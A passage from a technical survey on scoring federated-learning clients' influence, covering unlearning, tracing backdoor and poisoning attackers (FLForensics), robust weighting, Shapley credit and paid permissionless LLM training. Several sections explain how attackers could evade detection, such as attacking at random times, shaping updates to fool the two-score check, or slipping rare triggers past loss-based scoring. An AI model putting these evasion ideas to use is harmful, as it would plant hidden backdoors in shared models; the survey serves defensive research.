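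Most of the later work on parameter influence comes from federated unlearning, which aims to produce the model that would have resulted without a given client and yields the difference between that model and the original as a by-product. Some of these methods avoid the Hessian. Fraboni and colleagues consider it intractable for large models and prone to leaking information, so they compute only an upper limit on the length of FIP. The server takes the length of the client's combinatorial influence in each round, multiplies it by a growth factor for every local step since then, and adds up the results. This requires no extra upload and only one number per client. For the odd client in the ten-client example, the limit is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, which is exact because all of that client's contributions point in the same direction. The limit doesn't include the direction of the influence, so it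 cannot be converted into an effect on loss or accuracy, but it is still useful for unlearning. The server goes back to the last global model at which the client's limit was acceptably low, adds noise to hide the client's remaining influence, and continues training without the client.

*FedRecover* (2022) is more like Fed-Influence and was designed to recover from poisoning. Once the server has identified the malicious clients, it rebuilds the model from stored copies of the old global models and the remaining clients' old updates. Since the rebuilt model differs from the old one, the server corrects each stored update by an estimated Hessian times the difference, the same first-order idea as in Fed-Influence. The server infers the Hessian's effect from how past updates changed as the model changed, using L-BFGS, a standard optimisation technique, so clients upload no sampled gradients. It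 also asks the remaining clients for exact updates at the start, at regular intervals and at the end. These exact updates keep the error from building up unchecked, which Fed-Influence can only do by discarding information from earlier rounds. But each rebuild covers one set of removed clients, so scoring every client would still take one rebuild per client.

Other methods start from the finished model and take one Newton step, a jump to where the remaining clients' losses would have their minimum if their curvature were constant. In *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026), the estimated change from removing client c is

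1/(N − 1) × (inverse of the remaining clients' average Hessian) × (gradient of c's loss).

For the odd client at x = 1, this gives 1/9 × (1 − 10) = −1, which is correct. However, the formula does not account for which clients took part in each round, and it is reliable only near a minimum.

It also needs Hessians from the remaining clients, and much of the work in this area looks for ways around this requirement. *Forgettable Federated Linear Learning with Certified Data Unlearning* (2023) notes that inverting the matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters, while an iterative solution would need a round of communication with all remaining clients at each step. It uses the server's pre-training data instead. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) avoids writing out the matrix by multiplying the Hessian by vectors, each of which takes about as much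 computation as a gradient. *The Right to be Forgotten in Federated Learning* (2022) keeps only the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, which ignores all interactions between parameters.

When participants exchange models directly, without a central server, a client's influence reaches its neighbours first and the rest of the network later. *DICE* (2025) defines influence for this setting and estimates it from gradients during training, on the grounds that a calculation made only after training can't show how influence spreads. *Influence-Oriented Personalized Federated Learning* (2024) leaves each client out of a single round's average, records the losses and turns them into weights for the next average, so it measures influence only within one round.

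Nobody appears to have repeated Xue and colleagues' comparison with exact retraining on a larger federated model. The nearest evidence comes from removal methods that use similar approximations. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2024) lists tests of a diagonal-Fisher method on image networks as large as AlexNet and ResNet, but those tests measure the model after further training, which can correct errors caused by a poor estimate. *How many trained neural networks are needed for influence estimation* cites earlier findings that first-order estimates of a single example's influence in centralised training do not agree with the results of retraining. The alternative it examines requires training thousands of models.

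## Scores for a client's effect on a chosen prediction

Fed-Influence on parameters (FIP) measures how far a client moved the model, which can be a poor guide to how the client changed any particular answer. Take an image classifier with two parameters, u and v, and let its score for the label "bird" be

bird score = u + v · z,

where z is 1 if the picture contains a certain stripe and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier answers "bird" when the score is above zero. Suppose u = −0.1 and v = 0. If one client raises v by 50, the score of a picture without the stripe stays at −0.1 and the answer stays the same, although the parameters have moved a distance of 50. If another client raises u by only 0.2, the score becomes +0.1 and the answer flips to "bird".

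The large change is harmless on pictures without the stripe, but it also flips the answer on striped ones, so a client's effect depends on the prediction chosen. The gradient of the score with respect to (u, v) is (1, 0) for a plain picture and (1, 1) for a striped one. The effect of a parameter change on the score is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of the gradient. For the change (0, 50), the effect is 0 on the plain picture and 50 on the striped one.

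Calculating the influence on loss (FIL) for a single picture requires an estimate of FIP, so it takes at least as much computation, and errors in that estimate carry over. Another family of scores uses the clients' updates directly and needs less computation.

### Adding up gradient products

Choose an example and a label, and let g_t be the gradient of the model's loss on that example at the start of round t. If the round moves the model only a little, then

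change in loss ≈ g_t · (change in the model).

Under FedAvg, the change in the model is the sum of the clients' updates times their shares, so the change in loss splits into one term per client. Client k's part of the total fall in loss over the whole of training is approximately

− Σ p_k · (g_t · update of client k in round t),

summed over the rounds in which it took part. The parts for all clients add up to roughly the difference between the loss at the start and at the end. The server needs one extra gradient per round and one multiplication of two vectors per client, with no Hessian and no extra uploads. Like the Fed-Influence estimator, this is a first-order approximation, so it is least reliable when a single round changes the model a great deal.

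### Tracing an attack after it has worked

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, use such products to find the culprits after an attack has succeeded. The operator has already deployed the model, and someone has found a target input, meaning an input that the attacker wanted the model to get wrong. The method, FLForensics, takes the loss on this input with the attacker's label as if that label were correct. A falling loss then means that the model is becoming more inclined to give the wrong answer. Client i's score is

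s_i = − Σ η · (g_t · update of client i in round t),

where η is the server's step size. A client with a positive score has pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

The formula omits the client's share and treats each update as if it alone had moved the model. This doesn't affect the ranking if all shares are equal. In their experiments, Jia and colleagues also rescaled every update to length 1 before scoring it. The score therefore measures how consistently a client pushed the model towards the error, and is a poor measure of how much of the error the client caused. Multiplying an update by 100 doesn't raise the client's score. This is probably one reason the method identified every client correctly for scaling factors from 0.5 to 40.

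To calculate the scores later, the server has to keep old global models and the individual updates. FLForensics saves them only at checkpoints, by default every tenth round. For an image model trained for 1,500 rounds with 100 clients, the 150 checkpoints took up 15 gigabytes. With only 10 checkpoints, the method still flagged every malicious client, but it also flagged three honest ones.

Storage would be a bigger problem for phones. A run like the Japanese keyboard's, with 6,500 devices per round and 3,000 rounds, would need 7.8 terabytes to store the updates from 300 checkpoints of a model with a million parameters. Even then, a phone that took part in two rounds would have only a 19% chance of appearing in at least one checkpoint. Jia and colleagues tested rounds that included just 10% of the clients, but they saved every round in those tests. Like Fed-Influence, the method can't run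 under standard secure aggregation. The researchers also acknowledge that an archive of updates creates a privacy risk if someone breaks into the server after training.

### Honest clients with the attacker's label

The main difficulty is that some honest clients score as high as malicious ones. If the attacker's label is "bird", an honest client with many bird pictures makes the model more likely to predict "bird" in general, including on the attacker's marked picture. In the two-parameter classifier, the honest client raises u, while a malicious client raises v.

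| Client | Change to (u, v) | Effect on the striped picture's bird score | Effect on the plain picture's bird score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | (0, +0.2) | +0.2 | 0 |
| Honest, many birds | (+0.2, 0) | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Honest, few birds | (−0.1, 0) | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The server can distinguish the first two clients by their scores for the plain picture, but not by their scores for the striped one. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, s′, for an input that the attacker did not target, using the same method and the attacker's label. By default this input is random noise, since the server may have no real data. A malicious client should have a high s and a low s′, and an honest client with much of the target label should score high on both.

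The method then divides each score by its range, so that both count equally, and groups the clients by their two scores using HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups in advance and can leave isolated points out of every group. Groups with a positive average s are suspects. For each suspect group, the server divides the total s′ by the total s, and labels the group malicious if this ratio is at or below the same ratio for all suspect groups together. It judges isolated clients one by one against the same threshold.

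Suppose 20 clients have s = 10 and s′ = 1, and 10 others have s = 8 and s′ = 8. The overall ratio is (20 + 80) / (200 + 80), or about 0.36. The server labels the first group malicious because its ratio is 0.1, but not the second group, whose ratio is 1.

This threshold is an average of the groups' ratios, so at least one suspect group always falls at or below it. The method therefore flags at least one group as malicious whenever any group has a positive average score, even if the error was an ordinary one. Jia and colleagues suggest first checking whether the input was a target. If s′/s lies between 0.2 and 5 for every suspect group, the two inputs look alike and the server should treat the error as ordinary. In a test on 50 inputs of each kind, this check correctly identified 96% of the targets and 98% of the ordinary errors.

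### How often it was right

The experiments covered five datasets: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), MNIST (handwritten digits), Sentiment140 (tweets) and ImageNet-Fruits (photographs of fruit). By default, 20% of the clients were malicious, which was 8 of 40 clients for ImageNet-Fruits and 20 of 100 for the other datasets. Every client took part in every round, and the malicious ones attacked each time.

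The researchers used three attacks. In the first, the backdoor attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attackers trained on marked examples and did not enlarge their updates (a scaling factor of 1). In the second, "A little is enough" (ALIE), they planted the same kind of backdoor but calculated their updates by solving an optimisation problem. In the third, Edge, they mislabelled unusual but unmarked inputs, such as unripe bananas labelled as cucumbers.

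| Dataset | Scaling attack | ALIE | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no errors | no errors | 2 malicious clients missed |
| Fashion-MNIST | no errors | no errors | no errors |
| MNIST | no errors | no errors | no errors |
| Sentiment140 | 2 honest clients accused | no errors | 3 honest clients accused |
| ImageNet-Fruits | no errors | no errors | 1 honest client accused, 1 malicious client missed |

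A version without the second score accused between 10% and 16% of the honest clients in 13 of these 15 cases. Honest clients with the attacker's label are therefore a real problem, and the second score mostly solves it. For comparison, FLDetector, which looks during training for clients whose updates are inconsistent, missed 17 of the 20 attackers in the scaling attack on CIFAR-10 and accused 43 of the 80 honest clients.

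Finding the malicious clients also helped repair the model. In the Edge attack on CIFAR-10, the model gave the attacker's answer on 17.4% of target inputs. After the server retrained without the accused clients, the rate fell to 5.6%, even though two attackers had escaped detection.

These results are strong for attacks in which a fifth of the clients are malicious and attack constantly. Jia and colleagues did not test attacks with fewer than 10% malicious clients because they considered smaller groups ineffective. But the single-round replacement described earlier needed only one client. If that round fell between two checkpoints, the server would have no record of the malicious update.

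### Attackers who try to avoid detection

Jia and colleagues also tested attacks meant to be harder to trace. When attackers poisoned their updates only every second or every fifth round, FLForensics still found all of them without falsely accusing any client. The timing of the checkpoints may partly explain this result. If attacks and checkpoints are counted from the same round, every checkpoint falls on an attack round when attackers poison every second, fifth or tenth round.

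Attacks at random times test the method better. When each attacker had a 50% chance of attacking in a round, the backdoor worked 55% of the time and the method missed 2 of the 20 attackers. At a 20% chance, the backdoor worked 20% of the time and the method missed 7. When the trigger appeared at a random place in each picture, the method missed 6, but the backdoor worked only 10% of the time. With a four-pixel trigger, the backdoor almost never worked, and the method missed all 20 attackers and wrongly flagged 10 honest clients.

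The researchers conclude that an attacker can avoid detection only by making the attack weak. That fits their tests, which varied the timing and the trigger but included no attacker that designed its updates around the two scores. In the two-parameter classifier, a malicious client could send (+0.2, +0.2), which raises its ratio from 0 to 0.5 and makes it look more like an honest client with many birds. Normally this would have a drawback for the attacker, because the model would start to detect birds in plain pictures. But if the attacker knows that the server's second input is random noise, it might train the model to classify noise as a bird, which could leave answers on real pictures unchanged. The server can respond by using a real picture instead of noise, which worked about as well in the paper's tests.

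The supporting theorems are inconclusive because they rest on assumptions that, as Jia and colleagues accept, may not hold in practice. They assume that, at every checkpoint, each malicious update favours the wrong answer on the target at least as much as any honest update does, and favours the same label on the other input no more than any honest update does. They also assume that the loss is linear near the current model and that all clients take part. The ordering of the scores follows almost immediately from these assumptions.

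FLForensics does not work against untargeted attacks, because it relies on a contrast between an input the attacker targeted and one the attacker did not.

### Using the scores as weights

A server can also use gradient products during training to give less weight to clients that seem to be doing harm. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose one such method, FedIF, in *Lightweight and Robust Federated Data Valuation*. It adapts TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020 to score single training examples. Tang and colleagues describe their work as the first to bring this idea to federated learning, although the FLForensics score is nearly the same gradient product.

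FedIF replaces the single target input with a validation set, which the server holds itself. In the experiments it was 20% of the test images, or 2,000 pictures. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It calculates the gradient of the loss on the validation set at the current global model.
2. It rescales each client's update to length 1 and multiplies it by minus this gradient. A positive result means that the update should reduce the validation loss.
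3. It maps the round's results onto a scale on which the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
4. It updates each selected client's running score, for example to 0.7 times the old score plus 0.3 times the new result. Absent clients keep their old scores.
5. It averages the local models with weights in proportion to the running scores.

Suppose three clients all have running scores of 0.5 and obtain results of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.4. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the results become 1, 0.8 and 0. The running scores are then 0.65, 0.59 and 0.35, which give weights of 41%, 37% and 22%. A harmful client keeps much of its weight until it has done badly repeatedly, so the smoothing is of little use in a network where a phone appears only once or twice. All clients start at zero, so newcomers have less weight than clients with a good record.

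Rescaling the updates matters most when clients add random noise. If a model has a million parameters and a client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each, the noise has a length of about 100. Nearly all of the noise is irrelevant to the validation loss, but its product with the gradient can by chance be as large as that of a useful update of length 1. Dividing each update by its length makes the noisy client's result about a hundred times smaller.

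Tang and colleagues trained image classifiers for 100 rounds, using 10 of 100 clients in each round. They compared FedIF with plain FedAvg and with AFedSV, which weights clients by their estimated Shapley values. A client's Shapley value is its average effect across many possible groups of clients. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the most severe version of each disturbance.

| Condition | FedAvg | AFedSV | FedIF |
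|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 62.5% | 63.1% | 63.6% |
| 70% of clients with 70–80% of their labels wrong | 44.3% | 49.1% | 51.7% |
| 60% of clients adding strong noise to their updates | 36.7% | 50.1% | 56.1% |
| 70% of clients with 70–80% adversarial images | 56.0% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

On Fashion-MNIST, AFedSV was slightly better than FedIF in several of the noisy conditions. Clients slightly altered the adversarial images in the last row to mislead the model. FedIF did not help against these images, and Tang and colleagues explain that they can produce updates in much the same direction as clean images do.

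FedIF's claimed advantage is speed. The paper reports that it is up to 450 times faster than AFedSV, and its timings support this. Scoring and averaging took FedIF 0.16 seconds per round on Fashion-MNIST, against 71 seconds for AFedSV. On CIFAR-10 they took 0.18 seconds against 92, a factor of about 500. Plain averaging took less than a thousandth of a second, but the fraction of a second that FedIF adds to each round is unlikely to matter.

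None of these tests included a backdoor. A client that trains on ordinary data as well as marked examples can reduce the validation loss and earn a high weight. FedIF rescales updates only to score them and then averages the local models at full size, so a client with a positive score can still scale up its update and replace the model. A server that uses FedIF would also need a bound on the norm of each update.

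### Pushing the model and changing the outcome

Gradient products and removal can give quite different scores for the same client. In the ten-client example, nine clients pull x towards 0 and the odd one pulls it towards 10. The table splits x's movement in each round into the part from the odd client's update and the part from the other nine.

| Round | Odd client's update times its share | The other nine together | x after the round |
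|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | +0.475 | −0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | +0.4625 | −0.3375 | 0.875 |
| Total | +1.4375 | −0.5625 | 0.875 |

The odd client's direct contributions add up to about 1.44, yet removing it from all three rounds would lower x by only 0.875. The difference comes from the nine other clients, which pushed x down by 0.5625 after the odd client had pushed it up. Without the odd client, x would have stayed at 0 and their updates would have been zero. In the summed score, this correction is assigned to the nine clients, whereas the effect measured by removal includes it in the odd client's influence.

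Scores based on loss differ in the same way. For a test example that resembles the odd client's data, the loss is ½(x − 10)². The odd client's gradient products over the three rounds add up to 13.8, but removing the client would raise the loss by only 8.4.

The gap between the summed score and the effect of removing the client grows with time. Once x has settled near 1, the odd client pushes it up by 0.45 each round and the others push it back down. After 100 rounds, the odd client's contributions total about 45, while the effect of removing it is still 1. A summed score therefore depends heavily on how many rounds a client joined, and it is hard to compare between clients that joined different numbers of rounds.

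A summed score can also be too small. In the variant where x starts at 10, the odd client's first update is zero, so its gradient product is zero for any loss, but its FIP after that round is −0.5.

Removing a client is the right comparison for an operator who wants to know what the model would be like without it, for example because a hospital has withdrawn consent or the operator hopes to repair the model by retraining. Summed products are more useful for finding which clients pushed the model towards a particular answer. If honest clients constantly oppose an attacker, it may have little net effect, but its score still includes every attempt.

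That record can mislead an investigator too. If the odd client takes part only in round 1, its summed contribution stays at 0.5, but its FIP is only about −0.0005 ten rounds later. A client that long ago planted a backdoor, which has since been overwritten, could score as high as the one responsible for the current error. It makes sense to use the summed score to find suspects and, if there is enough compute, to retrain without them to check whether the error disappears.

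### Paying participants by their effect on the loss

Some recent projects train language models with participants whom nobody has vetted, and pay them according to scores of this kind. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe a system called Gauntlet and its use in training a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could register and submit updates in return for cryptocurrency tokens. A validator, a computer that judges the submissions, calculates

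LossScore = loss before − loss after applying a small multiple of the participant's update.

For a small enough step, the change in loss from a participant's update is proportional to the gradient product. The validator avoids this first-order approximation by measuring the loss directly on a random sample of the training data, but it must run the model again for each participant. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, it could evaluate only five participants per round.

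The raw scores were too noisy to use, because a participant that did the same thing in consecutive rounds could get very different scores. But within a round, participants that had processed more data tended to score higher, so Lidin and colleagues converted the scores into rankings and fed these into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. In a simulation, a participant with twice the usual data reliably received a higher rating, and one whose model was three steps out of date received a lower one.

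Rankings discard the size of an improvement, and with it some information about timing. The survey *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) similarly argues that a contribution in a critical phase of training is worth far more than the same work after the loss has levelled off, and that rewards based on computing time or Shapley values don't reflect this difference.

Participants can see each other's uploads, so one could copy a good update and collect a reward for it. To prevent this, the validator assigns each participant its own portion of the data. It then checks whether the update reduces the loss more on that portion than on randomly chosen data, as it should if the participant trained on the assigned portion.

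The server side also limits each participant's weight. Each round of the 1.2-billion-parameter run gave equal weight to the 15 participants with the best records and none to the rest. The final step kept only the sign of each parameter's combined change, which fixed how far the model moved. One participant with a very large update could still have decided most of the signs, so Lidin and colleagues rescaled all contributions to the same length. They warn that the score may miss some malicious behaviour, and that a participant could send a damaging update before its rating falls.

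*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a later run that used the same system to train a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with at most 20 per round. On average, 24.4 were active and the validator accepted 16.9, so each accepted participant had a share of about 6%. The system again rescaled the updates, this time relative to their median length, so that none could dominate. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B.

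These runs combine open admission with shares typical of a small group of hospitals. A participant with a 6% share per round and updates of ordinary length could move the model by the length of one full update in about 17 rounds if no other updates opposed it. To do so, it would have to stay among the best contributors, and each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. But because LossScore measures performance on ordinary text, a participant that trained properly and added a few examples of a rare trigger might lose very little of its score, and neither report includes a test of this.

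Another project pays participants for the work they do rather than for their effect on the loss. In *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025), each participant trains only some of the model's layers. Validators repeat part of a participant's computation, at times the participant can't predict, and pay according to the number of training passes it has completed. Quinque and colleagues also designed a Shapley-based score for each participant's effect on the loss, but left it out of the first release. Repeating the computation can expose a participant that tampers with its results while a validator is checking, even if the tampering doesn't affect the loss on ordinary text.

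## Influence, credit and blame

When a hospital withdraws from a federated network, its partners want to know how the model would change without it. A company that expects payment for its data wants to know how much of the model's performance came from that data. An operator who discovers a backdoor wants to know which clients acted maliciously. These questions can have different answers, but researchers often design one score to answer more than one of them. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) uses the same measure to reward informative clients and to give adversarial ones less weight. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues also want their scores to serve both fair payment and the detection of misbehaviour.

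### Dividing the credit

Suppose clients A and B hold the same data and client C holds different data. A model trained by A, B or both is 50% accurate. A model trained by C alone is 40% accurate, and adding A, B or both raises that to 90%. For simplicity, a model with no clients scores zero.

Leave-one-out compares the full group with the group minus one client. Without A, the accuracy is still 90%, so A scores 0, and so does B. Without C, it falls to 50%, so C scores 40. These scores correctly measure how accuracy would change if one client left, but they are a poor basis for payment because no client gets credit for the other 50 points.

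The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, divides the whole result among the clients. Each client's share is the amount it adds when the clients join one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 50 | 40 |
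| C, A, B | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Average | 25 | 25 | 40 |

One can get the same numbers without listing the orders. Write v(S) for the accuracy of a model trained by the group S, |S| for the size of that group and n for the number of clients. Then

Shapley value of client i = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i. For A, this is 1/3 × 50 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 50 + 1/3 × 0 = 25.

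*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) lists four conditions that only the Shapley value meets in full. First, the scores add up to the performance of the full group. Second, two clients that add the same to every group get the same score. Third, a client that adds the same fixed amount to every group gets that amount, so one that never adds anything gets zero. Fourth, if the performance measure is the sum of two measures, each client's score is the sum of its scores under the two. The first condition matters for sharing out a payment, but the paper notes that it is disputed in machine learning, where many applications, such as finding bad data, use only the ranking of the scores.

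Neither score says anything about malice. If A had also planted a backdoor, an ordinary accuracy test would still give it 0 and 25.

An exact Shapley value needs a model for every possible group of clients, which means 8 models for three clients (counting the empty group), 1,024 for ten, and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes the usual shortcut of averaging over a random sample of the orders in which clients could join. Most federated methods also avoid retraining. They combine the updates from one round in different groups, test the resulting models, and add up or average the scores over the rounds. Every group then starts from a global model that all the clients have already shaped, so the score leaves out the sequential part of a client's influence.

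Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose Fair-Private, a score that takes less computation. It averages the effect of removing a client from the full group with the effect of adding it to an empty one. In the example, A gets (0 + 50)/2 = 25 and C gets (40 + 40)/2 = 40. These match the Shapley values, although the two methods differ in general. Like leave-one-out under secure aggregation, Fair-Private relies on each client's own report. Everybody-Else, which doesn't need these reports, gives A and B 28.75 each and C 32.5. The gap between C and the others is narrower because every client's score depends partly on what the rest achieved. Everybody-Else also doesn't guarantee a score of zero for a client that adds nothing.

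### Clients that duplicate one another

Two attackers can be in the same position as A and B. Take the ten-client example again, but with two attackers whose optimum is 10 and eight ordinary clients whose optimum is 0. The model settles at x = 2. Suppose it gives the attackers' answer to some input whenever x is above 1. Without one of the attackers, x settles at 10/9, or about 1.11, and the answer is still wrong. Without both, x is 0 and the answer is right. An operator who removes one client at a time therefore sees no change in the answer, even though the two attackers together cause it.

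Fed-Influence on parameters (FIP) does better here because it measures x itself. It gives each odd client −0.89, and the sum, −1.78, is close to the pair's joint influence of −2. But FIP can also fail when no client has relevant honest data to oppose the attackers. In the earlier calculation of how planted behaviour fades, the behaviour settles at f / (f + h), where f is the fraction of malicious clients and h the fraction with relevant honest data. If h is zero, it settles at 1 whether there are two attackers or one. With two attackers among 100 clients, each closing a tenth of the gap per round, the behaviour reaches 0.998 after 3,000 rounds. If the server leaves out one attacker, it still reaches about 0.95. Each attacker's influence is therefore about −0.05, although their joint influence is about −1.

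Leave-one-out can also assign too much blame. If the model gives the wrong answer only when x is above 1.5, removing either attacker corrects it, so leave-one-out assigns the full effect to each. The Shapley value, calculated for the two attackers alone with the honest clients always present, gives each half of the blame in both cases. That division may be fair, but the operator can't tell from it whether removing one attacker would be enough.

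A participant can also register several times to raise its apparent contribution. Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, mention this tactic and say that it makes the Shapley value's properties particularly important, but those properties are not enough to prevent it. If A registers twice with the same data, three participants share the 50 points that A and B used to share. Each gets 16.7, so A's total rises from 25 to 33.3 and B's falls to 16.7. C would gain nothing by registering twice, because nobody else holds its data and its two registrations would split its 40 points equally. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume that participants do not register more than once.

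### Removing whole groups

The direct remedy is to remove several clients at once. For a group G,

joint influence of G = v(all clients without G) − v(all clients).

For A and B together, this is 40 − 90 = −50, subtracting in the same order as for FIP. This result can't be inferred from their individual scores, which add up to zero.

Measuring the influence of a group of clients is difficult because nobody knows in advance which clients belong together. Each group to be tested needs its own retraining or estimate, and the number of possible groups rises quickly with the number of clients.

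| Clients | Single clients | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 | 252 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 75 million |

An operator could save work by dividing 100 clients at random into ten groups of ten and retraining without each group in turn. These ten retrainings expose two interchangeable attackers only if both are in the same group, which has a 1 in 11 chance. On average, it would take 11 random divisions, or 110 retrainings, to get both attackers in the same group. With five attackers, any one of whom can maintain the backdoor alone, the chance that all five fall in one group is about 1 in 30,000.

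Training on small groups is better suited to finding duplicates. If the operator trains a separate model on each of the ten groups, a single attacker can be detected in its group because its duplicates are in other groups. The Shapley value similarly gives A and B credit because it includes groups that contain only one of them. But a client has a tenth of the weight in a group of ten and a hundredth in the full round, so an attack that works in the small group may fail in the full round. The operator may also miss attackers who need each other's help, because they end up in different groups.

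In practice, an operator would use other evidence to choose which groups of clients to test, such as the suspect clusters from FLForensics. Retraining once without a cluster measures the joint influence of its clients.

### How the averaging rule changes the scores

Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) tested how much contribution scores depend on the server's rule for combining updates in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with five clients and repeated each experiment ten times. They compared FedAvg with four other rules: FedProx and FedNova, which are designed for clients with uneven data or computing power, and the robust rules Krum and Zeno. Zeno keeps the updates that most reduce the loss on the server's trusted data.

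Each client received two scores. One is a fast approximation of the Shapley value, and the other measures how closely the direction of the client's update agrees with that of the combined update. Each score adds up to 1 over the five clients, so an equal share is 0.2. In one experiment, the data were IID and the fifth client had flipped its labels.

| Rule | Direction score, attacker | Direction score, honest clients | Shapley-type score, attacker | Shapley-type score, honest clients |
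|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.188 | 0.203 | 0.192 | 0.191–0.222 |
| Krum | 0.173 | 0.200–0.211 | 0.198 | 0.194–0.207 |
| Zeno | 0.172 | 0.206–0.208 | 0.210 | 0.186–0.209 |

The direction score ranked the attacker last every time. The Shapley-type score ranked it among the honest clients and, under Zeno, slightly above all of them. Pejo and colleagues suggest that the robust rules had weakened the attacker's update so much that the attacker no longer harmed the groups it joined. If so, the low blame correctly measures the attacker's influence, since a blocked attack changes nothing, but it doesn't show that the client is honest.

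Pejo and colleagues conclude that the choice of rule substantially distorts scores. Their statistical tests support this for the direction score, which shifted significantly in most comparisons with FedAvg. The Shapley-type score had few significant shifts, and it varied a great deal between repetitions of the same experiment. Its standard deviation in the table ranges from 0.033 to 0.060, which is larger than any of the differences between clients. When one client held 51% of the data, its Shapley-type score was the lowest of the five under FedAvg (0.187) and the highest under FedProx (0.215), but a change of that size could easily be chance. The same client's direction score was 0.556 under both rules, so the direction score seems to have mostly followed the amount of data.

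Neither score reliably reflected data quality under every aggregation rule. In another experiment, between 0% and 100% of each client's labels were replaced at random. Under FedAvg, the direction score fell steadily from 0.215 to 0.173 as the noise increased. Under Krum, the client with entirely random labels scored higher (0.212) than the client with clean labels (0.188). The Shapley-type score showed no clear relation to the noise, and under FedAvg it was highest for the client with 75% of its labels replaced.

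In 2024, Geimer and colleagues found that the aggregation rule had larger effects on Shapley scores. They did more than 20,000 training runs with eight rules, four image datasets, three or five clients and no attackers. Changing the rule sometimes moved a client's share by as much as half of the total reward. When the clients held almost equal amounts of data, equal payments matched their dataset sizes more closely than any of the scores did. However, the study compared individual runs, so some of the apparent effect of the rule may be random variation.

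### Participants who distort the scores

Pejo and colleagues also tested whether a dishonest participant under FedAvg could raise its own score or lower a chosen rival's. They used the leave-one-out and Shapley-type scores, and tested each on a table of census records and on Fashion-MNIST.

On the census records, the participant raised its own Shapley-type score by an average of 236% over the whole run when the data were IID and 39% when they were not. Its leave-one-out score rose by more than 2,000% in both cases, but the original scores were close to zero and the absolute increase was no more than 0.008. The same behaviour often reduced the model's loss on the server's test data, and Pejo and colleagues question whether to call it malicious, since the participant did supply what the score was meant to reward. However, a lower loss on the test data doesn't guarantee a better model for new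 data. The results show that a client's credit can differ greatly from the value of its own data.

Lowering a rival's score was less attractive to the dishonest participant, whose own score always fell by more. Repeating the behaviour also raised the model's loss so far that ordinary monitoring would have caught it. The behaviour worked best when the rival's data differed from everyone else's, and had little consistent effect on the census records when the data were IID. On Fashion-MNIST with IID data, the rival's leave-one-out score fell by an average of 174%, so it often became negative. An operator who used the score to find harmful clients could then have blamed an honest one.

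Pejo and colleagues assumed that the attacker had extensive access. It could see the other clients' updates before the server combined them, and it could use the server's test data. They showed the increase in a participant's own score only on the smaller dataset, because raising the score required the whole test set. Keeping that data secret would therefore make the scores harder to distort. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) cites work on manipulating contribution scores with poisoned data and work on using such scores to make models more resilient, so a defence may depend on scores that the attacker can influence.

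### Rare data, useless data and effects on particular clients

The direction score found the label-flipper in experiments with IID data, where honest clients should agree. With non-IID data, honest clients can disagree with the average too. In *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning*, Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues (2026) studied two kinds of client that a single score tends to confuse. One is the "Maverick", an honest client with classes that few others hold, such as a hospital that specialises in rare diseases. The other is the free-rider, which contributes little or nothing but still receives the model.

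CELM estimates how well each client's local model has learned each class. The server starts with random noise and adjusts it to maximize the model's confidence that the input belongs to the class. A model trained on many examples of the class should reach a higher confidence. CELM then divides the credit for each class among the clients in proportion to these results and averages over the classes. With ten classes, a client whose model is the only one to have learned a class gets a tenth of all the credit from that class alone. If five clients' models have learned it equally well and the others haven't learned it, those five clients get a fiftieth each.

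The researchers also tested a method that weights clients by how closely their updates agree with the average. When a Maverick was present, the final model from that method classified 0% of the rare-class images correctly on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Equal weights gave 82% and 40%, and CELM gave 91% and 61%. The agreement score also failed to detect free-riders when a Maverick was present. AUROC measures the chance that a randomly chosen free-rider looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen contributor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10 with one free-rider, the agreement score's AUROC was 0.96 without a Maverick and 0.08 with one, meaning that with a Maverick the free-rider nearly always looked less suspicious than a contributor. CELM scored 1.00 in both cases.

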